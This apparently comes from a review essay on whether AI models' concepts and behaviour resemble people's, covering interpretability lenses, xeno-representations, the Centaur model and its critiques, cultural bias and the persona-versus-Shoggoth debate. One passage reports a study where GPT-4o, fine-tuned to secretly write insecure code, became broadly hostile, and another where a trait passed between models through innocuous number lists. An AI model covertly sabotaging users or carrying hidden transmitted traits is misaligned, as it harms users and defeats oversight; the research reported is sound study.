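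Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the J-space mostly handle low-level grammar and bookkeeping, so it would be a mistake to conclude that this nine-tenths of the model is alien. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense without the word "past" appearing in the J-space. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. Tense is a familiar concept, and the model was using it without being ready to name it, as most English speakers do.

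The researchers couldn't make sense of some J-space readings, and couldn't tell whether these were noise, concepts with no one-token name, or something real they had failed to recognise. The lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, nearly all of which people already use. If the model had a concept that nobody has a word for, the lens would show a jumble of loosely related words or nothing at all.

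### Distinctions without human concepts

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether models contain concepts that people lack. They first distinguish this from other senses in which people call AI alien. A system may have alien *capabilities*, as Pachocki suggests, if it surpasses people at some tasks and not at others. It may have alien *goals*, such as filling the universe with paper clips, which we could still describe. It may have alien *ideas* that scientists were unlikely to think of but can follow once they hear them. None of these requires a concept that people lack. An alien *representation*, which they call a xeno-representation, is a distinction that the model makes and uses but that has no adequate counterpart among human concepts.

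A mermaid, in their example, is not alien, because we know what a woman is, what a fish is and how to combine them. They contrast this with an imaginary feature in a model that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, and a late step in a program that changes its result. We could call this "broken expectation", but the feature might pick out something more exact that we have no phrase for.

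A counting argument suggests that some properties of a network's internal states may be impossible to describe. Any set of these states defines a property, namely being in that set. If there are infinitely many states, there are more such sets than finite descriptions, so some properties have no description. Real networks store numbers with limited precision and so have finitely many states, which weakens the conclusion. With N states there are 2^N properties, and each can be described, if only by listing its states, but most of these descriptions are far too long to use.

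A toy network of ten units, each on or off, has 1,024 states. If any set of states counts as a property, the network has 2^1024 properties, a number with 309 digits. Fewer than one in a thousand of these can be described in under 1,014 bits, so hardly any have a description much shorter than a full list of the 1,024 states with each marked as having the property or not.

### From possible distinctions to actual ones

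Ten light switches also have 1,024 states and 2^1024 properties, and nobody thinks that light switches have concepts we can't grasp. The argument applies equally to human brains. Like Yudkowsky's trillion-bit argument, it relies on counting what someone could specify, which doesn't show what exists.

Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They say that most of these properties are arbitrary cuts or noise, and that whether trained models contain any xeno-representations is an empirical question. I think we can add that every distinction a trained network uses has a finite description. The network's weights determine everything it does, and they fit into a finite file, so we could specify any such distinction by giving the weights and saying where to look.

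Having a model's billions of parameters doesn't explain how it works, though, so it could still contain xeno-representations, concepts that don't make sense to humans. Training rewards a model for predicting text or solving problems, whether or not humans can understand the steps it uses. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. It turned the numbers into angles and combined them with sines and cosines. Children don't learn to add this way, and the network's activity looked like a mess until the researchers explained it with mathematics that people have had for centuries.

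That case is a warning for anyone who wants to identify a xeno-representation. Pierucci and colleagues propose three signs: researchers can find the same structure repeatedly, changing it has a consistent effect on what the model does, and attempts to interpret it stay weak or unstable. They recommend comparing each change with random changes of the same size, and testing the effect on new data so that a chance pattern isn't mistaken for a discovery. The first two signs are good evidence that a structure matters, but the third shows only that nobody has understood it yet.

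We could strengthen the third test by asking people to learn the distinction from examples. A person might learn to sort new cases correctly without being able to say how, as wine tasters sometimes do. If trained people could do this, the distinction would be one that humans can learn, even if it had no name. If they kept failing while an unrelated AI model learned it easily, it would be a much better candidate for a distinction that humans can't learn.

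### Searching with human labels

Most methods for finding concepts in a model start with a human concept. To build a probe for truth, for example, researchers collect true and false sentences and train a simple program to use the model's internal activity to tell them apart. If it succeeds, the activity contains information about truth. Researchers can't build a probe this way for a concept they don't have, because they can't collect examples of it.

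Suppose researchers look for 100 human concepts in a model and find 90. This shows that the model has most of the concepts on their list, but not that 90% of its concepts are human, since it might have 100 concepts or 100,000. Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts in a space with room for far more, perhaps because those are what they look for. Pierucci and colleagues compare this puzzle to Fermi's question about why we see no extraterrestrials.

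Other methods start from the model's activity and split it into recurring features without using labels. But people or language models usually name the features afterwards, and researchers study the ones with clear names. The choice of objects in a study can also favor concepts that people already have names for. All 1,854 objects in the odd-one-out experiments have ordinary names, so the experiments couldn't reveal a category of things that people never thought to name.

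Lisa Schut and colleagues reduced this bias in a study of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They looked for concepts that appeared in its games but not in human ones, then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in such positions. Pierucci and colleagues would call these alien ideas rather than alien representations, since people could learn them. But the researchers had kept only concepts they could teach to another program, which filtered out some of the hardest ones before any grandmaster saw them.

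### Results that would favour each view

A fairer test would start with a random sample of a model's features, whether or not anyone can name them, weighted by how much each affects the model's behaviour. People would then try to learn each feature from examples. If they could learn nearly all of them, and the model's similarity judgments differed from the average person's no more than individual people's do, that would strongly support the near-human view for that model.

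The small-cluster view would have more support if much of the model's behaviour depended on features that other AI systems could learn but people couldn't. The evidence would be stronger if it came from a chatbot, because training on human text should make such features rarer. If independent systems trained without human data developed the same features that people couldn't learn, the Platonic hypothesis might even be right about machines, with humans as the exceptions.

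A test of the minimum-only view would have to include differences between people. Some people group objects more by use and others more by appearance, and a model may also differ from the human average in one of these ways. Human variation would be a better guide to AI than the minimum-only view allows if models mostly differed from the average in the same ways people do, but to a greater degree. If they differed in ways that hardly vary among people, we would learn little more about AI from a larger study of human differences.

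## Whether AI behaviour stays within the range of human behaviour

An AI model could share all our concepts and still behave as no person would. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, an attempt to make a model behave like people. Centaur is Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. Psych-101 records more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. A typical transcript gives the rules of a gambling game, then lists each of a participant's choices and its payoff.

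The team held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Before each choice, Centaur received everything that person had seen and done so far and gave a probability to each option. It typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had devised for particular tasks. These percentages are converted from the log scores in the paper. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

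Centaur also predicted people's behaviour better than Llama did in experiments outside its training data, including a set of logic problems and a familiar game retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships. In economic games, it correctly predicted human players' moves 64% of the time, but an artificial player's moves only 35% of the time. People in the original study also found the artificial player harder to predict.

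### Predicting a choice and making one

Predicting someone's next move is easier than behaving like them, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains. In one game, the first of two options pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. A program that always repeats the previous choice will correctly predict an adaptable player's choice in most rounds, because the player seldom switches. But when the program plays the game itself, it never switches, even after the odds swap.

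When Centaur played this game using its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it didn't adapt. Plain Llama adapted better, although it was worse at prediction. The comparison here was with a simple learning program, not with people. In another game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur, but its makers had reported that it explored much as people do and won about as many points. Players can win similar numbers of points through different sequences of choices, but that doesn't explain the disagreement about exploration.

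Other tests found abilities that people don't have. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from ours. According to O'Grady (2025), critics complained that it could recall too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable, describing the data Centaur generates as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour. Both assessments could be true, since a model can behave like a person in most experiments and very differently in a few.

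In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur follows an experiment's instructions. They replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on statistical cues in the record of participants' choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate them. But Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the record showed that these participants weren't always choosing J. A psychologist with the same record might also have ignored the new instruction. Centaur predicted better with the real instructions, so it made some use of them.

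### Imitation after fitting, and resemblance without it

Even a perfect imitation of people wouldn't show that AI systems naturally resemble us. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that a theory of the human mind should rule some behaviour out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or to find a memory easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could reproduce such patterns if they were in its data. If so, developers could fit the same network to an imaginary creature whose memory did work this way, and its success with humans shows only that the network is flexible.

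Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make the related objection in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that two systems can give the same answers by different means. They also report that other language models came about as close to human behaviour as Centaur on one well-known learning task. Those models had looked up a description of the task but had no special training on it. This result makes Centaur less remarkable, but it supports the near-human view better than Centaur does, because nobody had fitted those models to people's choices in that task.

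Plain Llama scored 56%, close to the specialised models, although its developers hadn't trained it to predict these experiments. This is also evidence that a model can resemble people without being fitted to their choices. However, it saw each participant's earlier choices, so it could have picked up that person's habits from the transcript. A stricter test is to give a model the task and record its own responses.

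We also have to decide which version of a model to test. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), compares base models, which have only been through pretraining, with the assistants that developers make from them. It uses Psych-201, a larger collection of about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. In three families of open models, the base version nearly always predicted people's responses better than the assistant did. The predictions got worse whether models were trained to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images.

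The average differences between base models and instruction-following assistants were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, but they grew in newer models. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The gaps were largest in tasks about language and reasoning. One likely reason is that developers reward correct answers, and people often make mistakes.

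We would expect this change if pretraining makes models more like people and later training makes them less like them. But a model can move away from the average person and still be within the human range. For example, a model that stops making common errors in logic may only have become more like a logician.

Language models also differ from people outside the narrow setting of the psychology laboratory. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared where the two click on real websites, apps and graphs, and found significant differences. The models had read plenty of text about web design, so the differences aren't due only to the oddity of psychology experiments.

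### Which people, and how varied

Models that answer like people may resemble some people much more than others. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to an OpenAI model and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and similar countries, and tended to be less like those of people in countries more culturally distant from the United States (a correlation of −0.70).

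In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues found a similar bias in five OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4o. All gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as a person from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's average in more than 70% of cases.

Such instructions seem to help much less with individuals. Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. This raised or lowered the accuracy of predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations. A model may be able to predict how the average Japanese and American answers differ but not what a particular Japanese woman of 35 will do next.

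Models also give less varied answers than people do. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Many people would also think of a river first, so this result needs a human comparison. In 2025, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to people and to a range of models, and the models' answers were much more like one another than the people's were.

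Whether this uniformity is unlike human behaviour depends on what we compare a model with. If we compare it with one person, it isn't surprising that it gives the same metaphor 50 times, since a person who couldn't remember the earlier requests might too. If it is supposed to represent a population, its answers are far too uniform. The similarity between models from different companies is stranger, because 25 people who had never met would probably produce more than two main ideas.

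The models' uniform answers are still within the human range, since a person could write any of those metaphors. But their uniformity means that today's models cover only a small part of that range by default.

### A character or an actor

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic have proposed the Persona Selection Model to explain why chatbots seem human. As Pierucci and colleagues summarise it, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, we could analyse the Assistant's beliefs, goals and habits in roughly human psychological terms. If it behaved badly, that would probably be because training had selected a worse character or given it bad traits.

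The rival Shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, holds that the underlying network is itself an agent playing the part of the Assistant. The network's own goals could be alien or inscrutable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah treat this view as one end of a range of hypotheses, and use it to test whether personas explain all of a model's behaviour.

Some of the best evidence for personas comes from training that has unexpectedly wide effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code. When the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same in both cases, but only the secret sabotage suggests a malicious author. OpenAI researchers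 later found a feature inside the model that strongly influenced this behaviour and was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

Some AI behaviour also can't be explained by any character a model plays. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) told one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a second model on the numbers, and it then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. This worked only when the two models had the same or nearly the same starting weights. No person could come to love owls from reading lists of numbers.

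The owl experiment shows that a network can respond to things that a human-like character would not notice, but it doesn't establish the Shoggoth view's claim that the network has goals of its own. A preference that persisted whichever character the model was playing would be better evidence for that claim. Researchers could have one model play many characters with conflicting aims, then check whether the characters' choices consistently served a goal that none of them had.

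The Persona Selection Model also only partly supports the near-human view. People write about gods, ghosts and murderous computers as well as people, so a persona drawn from human text needn't have a human personality. A persona with ordinary motives may also have knowledge and skills that nobody with those motives has ever had.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI will probably combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few humans would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which far exceed people at some things and fall well below them at others. Schneider warns that anyone waiting for AI to become just like us before it overtakes us may be unprepared. A system could become more capable than people overall without ever having a human pattern of strengths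 and weaknesses.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it thinks like us. It can be outwardly familiar, by acting as we do, or inwardly familiar, by using the same mechanisms. They call AI the strangest intelligence we have met, but most of their reasons concern its materials, architecture and origins. Those are reasons to expect inward strangeness, but an inwardly strange system could still act much like a person.

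Chilson and Schwitzgebel's clearest behavioural example comes from image recognition. A change to a photograph that is too slight for people to see can make a program label it as something completely different. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such programs can be responding consistently to real patterns in the image that people don't see. The mistake is therefore not random, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to human errors with optical illusions.

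Centaur, a more recent example, predicts people's behaviour better than most specialised models and can recall more digits than a person could. Yet Namazova and colleagues found that it did worse than people at a card-sorting test in which the player must work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. Centaur kept using the old rule after a change, and lost track of the right rule, more often than people do. In people, good short-term memory tends to go with better performance on such tasks.

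Commercial systems also have uneven abilities. Claude leads some of Anthropic's research but does none of it fully autonomously, whereas a person who could lead that much research could usually finish at least a small project alone. This difference may be partly due to what Anthropic allows Claude to do. Such examples become outdated quickly because developers work on failures once people notice them.

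Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a system can make absurd mistakes and still be intelligent, or get a high IQ score and still lack broad abilities. IQ tests are informative about people because people who do well on them tend to do well at certain other things, but the same abilities may not go together in a machine.

### Two ordinary scores, one extraordinary combination

Suppose two traits have a correlation of 0.9 in humans, and an AI system scores two standard deviations above the human average on one and two below it on the other. Each score is well within the human range, since about one person in 44 scores at least that high on the first trait and about one in 44 scores at least that low on the second.

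To see how unusual the combination is, we can use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how traits vary together. For two traits with correlation *r*, and scores *x* and *y* in standard deviations from the average, the squared distance is

(*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²)/(1 − *r*²).

The squared distance here is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or 80. If the traits follow a normal distribution, the chance that a random person is at least this far from the average is e^(−40), about 4 in 10^18. The chance of finding at least one such person among 8 billion is about one in 30 million. By contrast, someone who scored two standard deviations above average on both traits would have a squared distance of 4.2, and about 12% of people are at least that unusual.

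The result depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation between the traits | Squared distance for scores of +2 and −2 | People at least this unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 4 in 10^18 |

Few pairs of mental abilities have a correlation as high as 0.9, so a mismatch between two traits will usually be less extreme. But many small mismatches together can be very rare. If a system had scores of +2 and −2 on each of ten unrelated pairs of traits, and the correlation within each pair was 0.5, the chance of a person being at least that unusual would be less than 1 in 10^23.

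The normal distribution also makes real people look more regular than they are. Scores from healthy people would make Henry Molaison's combination of normal intelligence and severe amnesia seem nearly impossible. Anyone who says that a system's profile is outside the human range therefore has to compare it with people with brain injuries or unusual development, as well as with typical volunteers.

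An AI system can still combine human traits in a way that no person does. Barnett and colleagues could find a human precedent for each item on a list of AI misbehaviour, but separate precedents would not show that any one person had ever combined those behaviours. The combination also matters in practice. We trust a surgeon with a steady hand and a good memory partly because people with those traits can usually also tell when something has gone wrong. With an AI system, we would have to check that it can too.

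### What the near-human view has to show

To support the near-human view, researchers would have to compare whole profiles of abilities. They could give a large set of tests to thousands of people and many AI systems, then check whether the scores correlate in the same way in both groups. The results would support the view if most systems were no farther from the human average, by a measure like the Mahalanobis distance, than some real people are. They would count against it if each score looked normal for a person but the combinations didn't. Human variation would then be a poor guide to predicting one of an AI system's abilities from another.

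Systems would also have to fail in the ways people do. Correct answers are weak evidence of similarity because the problem determines them. A teacher who sees two students give the same right answer learns little about how they worked, but if they make the same odd mistake, she suspects they used the same method. For this reason, Centaur's difficulty in predicting an artificial player supports the view, while its failures at card sorting count against it.

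Models' failures would have to match people's under new conditions, since the training data describes most of the famous human errors. A model that makes the usual human mistake on a textbook psychology puzzle may only be repeating the textbook's description of it. Researchers would need new puzzles, and would have to record both people's and models' mistakes before publishing either set. They would also need conditions more extreme than those in the training data, such as much longer lists or much larger stakes. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) notes that nobody has yet tested whether models trained on Psych-101 can reliably predict people's behaviour under conditions that produce more extreme results than any in that collection.
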